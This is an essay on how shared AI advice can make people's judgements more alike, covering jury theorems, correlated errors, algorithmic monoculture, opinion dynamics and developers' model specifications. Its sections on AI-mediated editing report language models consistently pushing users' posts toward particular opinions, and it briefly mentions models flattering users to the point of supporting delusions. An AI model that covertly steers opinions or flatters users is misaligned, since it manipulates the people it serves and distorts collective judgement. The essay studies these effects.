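The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters n grows. According to Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). With 1,001 voters who are each right 60% of the time, that probability is less than one in 400 million. If p is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

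Shared advice breaks the independence condition. Suppose the same 1,001 people can consult a model that is right 80% of the time. Each has a 30% chance of adopting its answer and otherwise decides alone. Individual accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. But when the model is wrong, only 42% of people (0.7 × 0.6) get the answer right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority is now right about 80% of the time, whereas without the model it was almost always right.

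If only 10% of people adopted the model's answer, 54% would still be right when the model was wrong, and the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. If more than one person in six adopted it, fewer than half would be right when the model was wrong. Aksu proves more generally that a shared cause of error sets a minimum on the majority's error rate exactly when it can push voters' accuracy below one half.

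For numerical estimates there is a similar limit. Page gives the expected squared error of an average as

B² + (1/n) Var + ((n − 1)/n) Cov

where B is the bias that everyone shares, Var is the variance of one person's error, and Cov is the average covariance between two people's errors. Set B to zero, write σ² for the variance, and let ρ be the correlation between two people's errors, so that the covariance is ρσ². The expression becomes (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average of m independent people would have an error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

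m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, a hundred people count as about nine independent people, and a million count as about ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, which is probably an overestimate. At that correlation, asking three models would be worth about 1.2 independent opinions.

### When advice improves people but not their average

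The weight-of-advice model makes it possible to put the gain and the loss side by side. When everyone receives the same advice a, person i moves from x_i to

z_i = (1 − w)x_i + w·a

Let b be the bias that people share, σ the standard deviation of their independent errors, and d the model's error. Then

error per person = ((1 − w)b + wd)² + (1 − w)²σ²

error of the average = ((1 − w)b + wd)² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

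Both are mean squared errors. Only the part from independent mistakes shrinks as the group grows. The table uses 1,000 people, σ = 10 and w = 0.5.

| People's shared bias | Advice | Error per person | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Off by 3 | 27.25 | 2.275 |
| 5 | None | 125 | 25.1 |
| 5 | Off by 3, same direction | 41 | 16.025 |
| 5 | Off by 3, opposite direction | 26 | 1.025 |

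In the unbiased group, advice cuts each person's error by almost three-quarters but makes the error of the average more than twenty times as large. By Page's identity, the group's error rises by 2.175 because advice lowers the average individual error by 72.75 but lowers the variance of people's answers by 74.925. If the model's error varies from question to question with a typical size of 3, the errors of people who follow its advice have a correlation of 2.25/27.25, or about 0.08. The effective number of people in the group of a thousand is then about twelve.

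When people share a bias of 5, averaging their answers cancels their independent errors but not the bias. Advice that is off by only 3 improves the average, even if it errs in the same direction.

In general, advice helps the average if

((1 − w)b + wd)² − b² < (1 − (1 − w)²)σ²/n

In a very large group the right-hand side is close to zero, so for positive b the condition becomes −b(2 − w)/w < d < b. The model therefore has to be less biased than the crowd if it errs in the same direction. If it errs in the opposite direction, it can be more biased than the crowd, up to three times as biased when w is 0.5. An unbiased group gains only if the model is off by less than about 0.55 when the group has 1,000 members, or less than about 5.5 when it has ten.

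People in real crowds usually share biases. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. This makes the favourable rows of the table more realistic than the unfavourable one, but only if the model doesn't have the same bias. On technology questions, Spiro found almost exactly the same average error in the models as in the Metaculus community. With d and b that close, advice would barely change the crowd's average and would only move individual answers closer to the same wrong number.

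When machines do make different errors from people, a group can benefit from asking people and machines separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite evidence that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with machines'. In their procedure, a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. On six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and cost 28–44% less.

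### Two firms that hire with the same algorithm

A group can combine what its members know by averaging their judgments or through competition, which Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

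Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters, yet both firms would hire better people on average if both used recruiters instead. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

If both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets that ranking's second choice. If it uses a separate ranking of equal accuracy, its first choice will often be a different candidate who is still available. The theorem assumes that when two such rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second choice. The second firm therefore prefers a separate ranking when the two are equally accurate.

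Now improve the algorithm until a firm whose rival uses it is exactly indifferent between the algorithm and a recruiter. Let U_H be the expected value of the person a firm hires if it goes first with a recruiter. Let U_AH and U_HH be what it gets by going second with a recruiter, after a rival that used the algorithm or a recruiter. Because the firm is indifferent, the total value when both firms use the algorithm is

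W_AA = U_H + U_AH

and when both use recruiters it is

W_HH = U_H + U_HH

The other condition is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the other firm, so U_HH is larger than U_AH and W_HH is larger than W_AA. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total remains lower than with recruiters. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The harm can occur without the algorithm breaking down or meeting unusual conditions.

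Later work identifies conditions that limit how bad this can get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing their advice selfishly still hire people worth at least half of the best achievable total, provided every source of advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If there is no limit on how badly the sources can violate that condition, the loss has no bound. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the shared scores strategically instead of pursuing the top-ranked candidates.

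Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. He and Hedden simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates under three systems. A single algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates did best, followed closely by firms using their own estimates. A single algorithm no better informed than any one firm did worst. The value of a shared source therefore depends on how much separate information goes into it. A language model could resemble the averaging algorithm because it learns from the writing of millions of people, but much of what those people knew won't reach users if post-training makes the model keep returning to a few typical answers.

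### Which questions call for different conclusions

When a question has a known answer, different conclusions just mean that some people are wrong. Giving both sides equal space on such a question is false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined articles on global warming in leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. In an experiment, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) found that people who read articles with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that vaccines are safe than people who read only the evidence against a link.

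In the advice model, if readers are 90% sure of a true claim, take a balanced answer to mean it is 50% likely, and give that answer a weight of 0.3, their confidence falls to 78%. The practical difficulty is that a developer has to decide which questions are settled. If the decision is wrong, everyone who asks receives the same error.

**Uncertain research questions.** After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) used this history to argue that a scientific community can learn too quickly. In Zollman's simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods and see some of their colleagues' results. When everyone sees everything, the community settles on a method sooner but more often picks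 the worse one, because a run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better one. When scientists see fewer results or are stubborn, the community keeps trying both methods for longer. But when scientists both see few results and are stubborn, the community may take far too long to agree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that seeing fewer results helps only with difficult problems, such as those where the two methods are nearly equally good.

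Hedden and Raghavan reach a similar result for shared algorithms, and consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. Either everyone sees the same record, or people belong to separate groups that share only the first few results. They prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better when everyone sees the same record. The difference shrinks if the system deliberately tries neglected options, as Google and Netflix do. Sometimes a few people ignoring the recommendations is enough to shrink it.

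Philip Kitcher (1990) showed that a research community can also need its members to pursue different methods even when they agree about everything. Suppose a hundred scientists know that one method has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%, and that fifty people are enough to pursue either. If they all choose the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. If they split evenly and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. Kitcher suggested that ambition can help produce this split, since a scientist who pursues the less popular method will share the credit with fewer rivals. A model that correctly told all hundred scientists which method was more promising would therefore lower the community's chance of success if it led them all to choose that method instead of splitting evenly.

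It is less clear whether researchers who use the same model make the same choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out whole empirical studies, and its subtitle describes them as methodologically diverse and empirically consistent, but vulnerable in interpretation.

**Personal choices.** People with different lives should often reach different conclusions, so each person has their own best answer. Let these best answers have a standard deviation of τ. Suppose each person's own judgement of what is best for them is off by a typical amount σ, and everyone receives the advice that would suit the average person. Their average squared error is then

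(1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

With σ = 10, τ = 10 and w = 0.5, the error falls from 100 to 50. Generic advice helps here, even though it isn't tailored to anyone's circumstances, because people judge their own situations fairly poorly. If τ were above about 17, the same advice would increase the error.

In this example, the variance of people's conclusions is 200 before the advice and 50 after it. If everyone chose what was best for them, it would be 100, so the conclusions were too varied before the advice and too similar after it. A researcher therefore can't tell from a fall in diversity whether advice on personal choices did harm. The thousand people with job offers might have split 500 to 500 partly because many of them had misjudged their own situations.

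**Contested values.** When people disagree about how much liberty to give up for equality, there may be no true value θ against which to measure error, and certainly none that everyone accepts. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that an unpopular opinion may contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear their own opinion challenged hold it as a dead dogma. Voting gives another reason to want variety. An election is supposed to count many people's judgements, and if one closing question moved a tenth of the voters, the result would partly reflect the effect of that question.

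This doesn't make every agreement about values suspect. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, and few would want more disagreement about it. The test is whether people would still hold the view after hearing the best case against it.

### The case for agreement

Shared advice helps a person who simply needs a better answer. Each member of the unbiased crowd became far more accurate, and someone choosing a medical treatment doesn't benefit from an accurate crowd average that nobody will use. One shared source is also easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm determines who gets hired than when hiring depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms act.

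A group also benefits when its members agree on what happened. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's pictures of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, and those that make them converge. Matthews argues that language models belong in the second group because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. If models can settle what a video shows or what a law says, people can argue about what to do rather than about the facts, and fewer may end up in cults or at the political fringes. Matthews's main reservation is that models may flatter some users to the point of supporting their delusions.

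Matthews offers American network television as a precedent. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three evening newscasts, and the programmes were very similar. Americans had a broadly shared picture of events, but it came largely from official sources. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later the same opinions were acceptable on air. Viewers could not easily notice what all three networks left out, and people who compare several chatbots could have the same problem.

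### The case for variety, and a disputed theorem

Defenders of diversity often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). It reports that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to resemble one another.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation behind this claim. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, where higher points represented better solutions. Each problem solver had three numbers between 1 and 12, such as 12, 4 and 5, and looked that many steps ahead for a higher point. When it got stuck, the next member of the team continued from there. Over 1,000 such landscapes, teams of the nine best individuals reached an average height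 of 92.53, while teams of nine chosen at random reached 94.82. The random team did better 97.6% of the time. On one landscape, all nine of the best individuals used both 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) as false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that every individual sometimes fails, that somebody can always improve on any wrong answer, and that there are unlimited copies of each individual. If there are six kinds of problem solver, a random team of fifty will probably include all six and so always succeed, while the "best" fifty from a pool of 10,000 will probably all be copies of the single best one, which sometimes fails. Thompson also found that teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical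 random teams, and concluded that the simulation showed the value of randomness.

The replies have been mixed. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable. Grim and colleagues confirm the original simulation but show that its result depends on the landscape. When neighbouring points have similar heights, skill on one problem carries over to the next, as real expertise does, and teams of experts typically win. Romaniega changes the theorem's assumptions to ones he considers more realistic and derives the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have dismissed the theorem's relevance to democracy too readily. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem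 solving* takes what seems the safest position, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models can't reliably show when.

The theorem is therefore weak support for hiring people at random. But its strangest assumption, that copies of one algorithm all do the same work, is its most realistic one when many people consult one AI model. Thompson objects that ten people painting a house would divide up the work, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times. A million conversations with one model are much closer to the ten copies. Users differ, and what they add can get the group past a point where the model is stuck, but asking the model again adds little, however able it is.

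### Separating evidence from a common source

Agreement can be good or bad, so it would help to know what produced it. If evidence produced it, people would have reached a different conclusion had the facts been different, and the same conclusion from the same facts had they asked a different adviser. Agreement that comes from a common source fails one or both of these tests. The other adviser has to be a person or system that learned separately, because a second model trained on the same text may repeat the first one's mistake.

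Aksu's odds law shows how much the independence of sources matters. Suppose a source confirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Its confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If three such sources independently confirm a claim that started at even odds, the odds become 64 to 1. If three people, or a million, repeat what one source told them, the odds are still 4 to 1.

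In one of Matthews's examples, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether Renee Good had been trying to run over the immigration agent who shot and killed her in her car in Minneapolis. Grok answered that she had not. Others asked whether the agent was justified in using lethal force, and it again answered no. Matthews reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers to both questions.

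Footage can help to show what the car was doing. Grok cited an image and eyewitness testimony, so its answer should have changed if these had shown something else. A researcher could check this by giving it footage of other incidents. People can also watch the video themselves. Matthews did, saw the car veering away, and thought that footage released later confirmed it. Some people on X rejected that reading, so the models' agreement does not fully pass the test of asking someone else, but it is supported by evidence that doesn't come from a model. Agreement among the four models adds less evidence than agreement among four witnesses would because, as Matthews notes, the models' developers trained them on very similar text. Grok's answer displeased many of Musk's followers, which is a reason to doubt that its owner's politics produced it, but this doesn't make the models independent.

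Whether the force was justified depends on more than the footage. Two people who agree about every frame can still disagree about the legal standard, or about how much danger an officer should have to accept before shooting. Different footage might change the models' answer here too, so the answer could pass the first test. But the models must also have applied some standard, which they probably learned from the same writing. If users adopt the answer without examining that standard, they agree on this point at least partly because of a common source, even if they are right about what the video shows.

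## How small shared pushes grow through social influence and retraining

Someone who picks up a standard of judgement from a chatbot may repeat it to friends who never used the chatbot. Developers may then train the next model on what those friends post. Social influence and retraining can each repeat a small push many times, even one that didn't start with advice.

### Edits that shift opinions

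For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with a language model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how this kind of editing affects opinions. They gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on contested topics such as gun control and feminism, and told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers scored each original and edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their view.

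All nine models pushed opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases. The statements models wrote when asked for their opinions were a poor guide to how they edited posts, with a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but made posts less favourable.

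The classifiers labelled about 87% of the human posts correctly, and no human readers checked the edits, so the exact size of the shifts is uncertain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) offers some support from longer texts. It compared models' edits of 86 essays with the writers' own revisions from 2021, before ChatGPT, and found that the models changed the writing throughout.

### An unseen neighbour

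To see what such edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a 1990 model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of the opinion they started with, which has weight λ, and the opinions they see around them, which have weight 1 − λ. A high λ describes a stubborn person. The new element is an AI that edits what people see. When someone holds opinion x, others read

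f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is how much of the writer's own opinion remains. The AI acts like an extra, unseen neighbour who always holds the view ν and influences everyone.

Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that the network preserves averages, as it does when friends influence each other equally. If the average opinion starts at x₀ and now stands at x̄, the next average is λx₀ + (1 − λ)[m·x̄ + (1 − m)ν]. At equilibrium the average stops changing, so this expression equals x̄. Solving for x̄ gives

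x̄ = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

If λ = 0.2, m = 0.9, ν = 0.5 and the average starts at 0.6, one round of editing moves it to 0.59. The equilibrium is 0.16/0.28, or about 0.571, so the eventual shift is almost three times as large as the first one.

This amplification depends on people giving up their starting views fairly easily. At λ = 0.5, the eventual shift is slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. If people gave their friends' posts a weight of 0.3, which is typical for advice, λ would be 0.7 and the eventual shift would be about 40% of a single edit's. But the experiments behind the 0.3 figure mostly involve one round of advice from a stranger, so they may understate how much friends influence each other over many years.

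Even a perfectly central ν narrows the spread of opinions. If two towns with average opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 have no contact with each other and no AI, both averages stay where they are. If both towns use the same AI with ν at 0.5, the formula moves the averages to about 0.29 and 0.71. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.43, but the average across both towns stays at 0.5, so a pollster who tracked only that figure would miss the change. If people instead listened equally to everyone in both towns, conversation alone would cut the gap to 0.12 and the AI would add nothing. A central AI therefore has the most effect on groups that would otherwise stay apart.

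The linear formula assumes that edits pull opinions towards ν, but some edits may push them away. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' introductory example, a model turns a mild endorsement of AI in schools into an enthusiastic one. If edits made everyone more emphatic, they could widen the spread of opinions.

For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the straight line with curves estimated from the models' edits. They used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 people and assumed that 60% let Gemma edit their posts. The long-run average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average bias from a single round of editing. A ratio like this can be large partly because the single-round bias is small. The edits and the network came from data, but the starting opinions, the stubbornness and the spread of influence were simulated. Earlier experiments on people support the basic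 model of influence, but no one has yet tested it with an AI on a live platform.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews experiments that mix people with AI, which have had varied results. Interacting with an AI can amplify small biases in people's judgement. But when networks of participants revised stories, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better.

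A platform can also change the direction of the push. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 posts about abortion to test the instructions behind a button on X that asks Grok to explain a post. Grok's statements supported the position of pro-choice posts 35% of the time and that of pro-life posts more than half the time. When the researchers removed one instruction, which included "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, but the test shows how one instruction can affect what every user of a feature reads.

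### When the model learns from its users

So far ν has been fixed. A developer who retrains a model on what its users write will move it, and one might hope that this would restore some variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, studied this question for writing style. In their model, each writer has a preferred style r_i, and a pressure to conform, k, pulls the writer towards the assistant's style q. The writer ends up at

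(1 − k)r_i + k·q

When everyone has the same k, q cancels out of the difference between two writers' final styles, leaving (1 − k)(r_i − r_j). Retraining a shared assistant therefore shifts the writers' styles without changing how close together they are. The assistant's style ends up as a weighted average of the styles its users prefer, so its original slant disappears, but the narrowing of the writers' styles remains.

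Personalised assistants preserve differences between writers. If a share s of each assistant's new training data comes from its own user and the rest from everybody, two writers end up (1 − k)/(1 − sk) times as far apart as their preferred styles. With k at 0.6, writers keep 40% of their original difference if they share an assistant. With personalised assistants, they keep 67% if s is two-thirds and all of it if s is 1. In simulations with 100 writers, measured diversity tripled from 0.057 to 0.171 as s rose from 0 to 1.

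Thejaswi and colleagues modelled style, not opinions, and used no data from real writers. If the same result held for advice, a fully personalised assistant would keep people different by reinforcing each person's own habits. In the charity experiment, ChatGPT similarly affirmed most people's plans and left their donations about the same.

Some convergence is useful, because an AI that learns from everyone could combine what they know. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, asked when this works. In their model, each person starts with one piece of noisy evidence and then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The model shows whether this consensus is close to the average of the original evidence. It can't show whether AI reduces diversity, because everyone eventually agrees with or without AI.

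Without AI, the consensus gives too much weight to the majority if people talk mostly within their own group. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, so its evidence deserves 67% of the weight. If people are ten times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups, the larger group's evidence gets 78%. An AI could correct this by giving the minority more weight in training. At each step its output becomes

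new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current opinions

A low ρ means fast retraining. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ is below a threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves the consensus across the whole range of networks and patterns of AI use they consider, while above it some choices do. A model that retrains quickly learns from opinions that it has just influenced and that group loyalties have already distorted, while slow retraining preserves more of the earlier opinions. Even with fast retraining, a developer who knew exactly who listened to whom might still find weights that improved the consensus. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the result only for strongly segregated societies, though they note that this condition may not be necessary.

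When people rely only slightly on the AI, giving the minority extra weight improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation but makes it worse when segregation is very low or very high.

The same paper compares one global AI with several local ones. Each group has evidence only about its own topic. A local AI learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it most. Under these assumptions, local AIs improve the consensus on every topic, and replacing them with a global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one. The result depends heavily on the global AI using the same training weights for every topic. The theorem would not cover a global AI that learned to give more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil. Acemoglu and colleagues offer no data and leave experiments to future work.

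Even a steady supply of new evidence may not prevent a shared error. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled people who keep observing the world and consult an AI that learns from them. Each user treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats the user's own. The AI makes the same mistake about its users' views, so both sides count the same evidence repeatedly. If each of n users gives the AI's stated confidence a fraction a of its face value, and the AI gives theirs a fraction b, the group settles on a false belief whenever n·a·b exceeds 1. With 100 users, this happens when both fractions are above 0.1. People would probably give less weight to each person's view in a larger group, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users.

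Qiu and colleagues also looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose over time. Such evidence from actual use is rare, but it doesn't show what users concluded.

In Bos and Bosi (2026), *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, errors circulate between society and an AI that retrains on it. Let u be the share of people's information that comes from AI, v the share of error that checking removes, and g the factor by which social networks magnify an error as they pass it on. From their equations, errors die out when

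(1 − v)[(1 − u)g + u] < 1

If there is any checking, this holds unless g is above 1. The runaway case therefore requires networks that magnify errors, for example through algorithms that promote popular posts. Retraining speed doesn't appear in the condition, so in this model it affects only how fast errors fade or grow. Bos and Bosi present only theory and do not estimate g.

### When people stop producing knowledge for others

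An AI that gives everyone accurate, personal advice can still reduce what a society knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study a problem gain both, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. For instance, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online. If an AI solves the programmer's immediate problem, the programmer has less reason to make that effort, and nobody else gets the solution.

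Let X measure how precisely a community knows the general facts. These facts keep changing, so old knowledge loses value. If people's efforts add E and the world changes by an amount D, then

1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + D

When X is small, this is roughly X_next = X + E − D·X², so people must add an amount proportional to X² to keep the stock from shrinking. But their reward for effort depends on X, because knowing one's own situation is of little use without general knowledge. Near zero, the reward is proportional to √X. If a 1% fall in reward cuts effort by ε%, effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than X² as X shrinks, and a small stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing, which the paper calls knowledge collapse.

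More accurate AI lowers the reward for effort at every level of X. When ε is above 4, knowledge collapses from any starting level once AI is accurate enough. When ε is below 4, knowledge never disappears, but more accurate AI still reduces it, and beyond some level of accuracy the loss outweighs the benefit of better advice. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy the model implies, which is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn would help at any level of accuracy.

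This mechanism doesn't require a shared bias, and people's decisions could stay as varied as their circumstances while the shared stock of general knowledge shrank. But it depends on several strong assumptions, including that personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and, in the basic version, that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves cite AI's role in designing new proteins. When they let AI generate some knowledge, the stock can still fall sharply but no longer reaches zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its central results.

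The most important number, ε, has never been estimated, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi consider this consistent with the model, but note that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or spent the time they saved on harder problems. If the reasoning moved to private chats, AI developers may still be able to train on it, but other programmers can't read it.

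## What developers ask for and what their tests can detect

The companies that train these models publish documents describing how they want them to behave. One of these, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), describes the values and character the company wants its model Claude to have. In the section on honesty, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves, partly by "offering balanced perspectives where relevant". Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to answer in ways that help people weigh evidence, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the document as a crucial part of training.

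Balance helps prevent homogenization in one respect, because Claude can't give millions of people the same recommendation if it keeps its opinions to itself. But it still has to choose which considerations to raise. Anthropic forbids Claude from using "selective emphasis" to create a false impression, but this wouldn't stop it from giving everybody the same fair and accurate selection. Neither the passage on homogenization nor the one on political topics includes a way to find out whether users' views have grown more alike. Balance is also only a default, and businesses that build on Claude can switch it off, for example to provide debate practice.

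Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy towards all of them. The exercise is mainly for judging harm, since a request might be innocent from 999 people and dangerous from one. It comes close to the population question, because Claude could also use it to consider what the thousand people would conclude. But Anthropic has Claude look for the best way to respond to all of them, and a model that did this well would give all thousand much the same reply. The exercise leaves out the option of a policy that produces a range of different replies.

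OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in August 2026 and again on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October version, which groups the guidance under five values. One is human agency, which includes helping people make their own decisions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, because the form of an answer should suit each user's language and culture, but kept objectivity as a firmer rule. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one.

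The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics think, while the bad one silently adopts the critics' view. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

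This rule makes answers more balanced and less diverse, because it removes the differences that come from silently matching answers to users' politics. Removing those differences is probably good, since they mostly repeat what users already think. In the sample answer, supporters believe the decision restores judges' responsibility and checks agencies' power, while critics expect weaker expert regulation and more lawsuits. If OpenAI's models reproduced this answer faithfully, though, Democrats and Republicans would all learn about the decision through the same four arguments.

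Personal advice gets different treatment. Infobae describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. Advice given this way would vary to fit people's lives.

OpenAI has also promised never to use its own standing instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called for thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In a July 2025 version of Grok's published standing instructions, xAI told the model to look for sources representing all parties. These rules aim to prevent slant, but answers without slant can still all frame a question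 the same way.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. The survey measured what people want from a model, not what they conclude after using one, and OpenAI used their varied opinions to revise a single set of defaults. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the October version of the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

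### Whether small pushes add up

*AI character is a big deal* defends Anthropic's worry about talking to many people at once more fully than Anthropic does. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Forethought uses "character" to mean the stable dispositions that shape how a system behaves when a situation is ambiguous or its goals conflict. It compares choosing a model's character to deciding who gets hired for the future workforce of all humanity. It argues that even a modest effect in each conversation could add up to an enormous one across hundreds of millions of conversations. One of its examples is a user asking how to vote.

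Small effects on individual answers add up to a large one only if they mostly favor the same option. Suppose 100 million people ask about a choice, and each answer raises the chance of choosing one option by a tenth of a percentage point. No user would notice, but about 100,000 more people would choose that option. If each answer were equally likely to favor either option, independently of the others, the effects would nearly cancel, typically leaving a net difference of about ten people. So a disposition matters at this scale mainly because one model has it in every conversation.

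Forethought takes seriously several objections to its own view. Competition for users limits how far companies can depart from what users want, and may lead them to offer customisable models. Users also give instructions, and can often get round a model's dispositions if they try. On tasks with a checkable answer, a model's character can make little difference. Nudges from a model may also matter less than incentives. An AI adviser might influence how much computing power a company devotes to safety research, for example, but people would make the final decision, and market forces and the priorities of the company's leaders would affect it far more.

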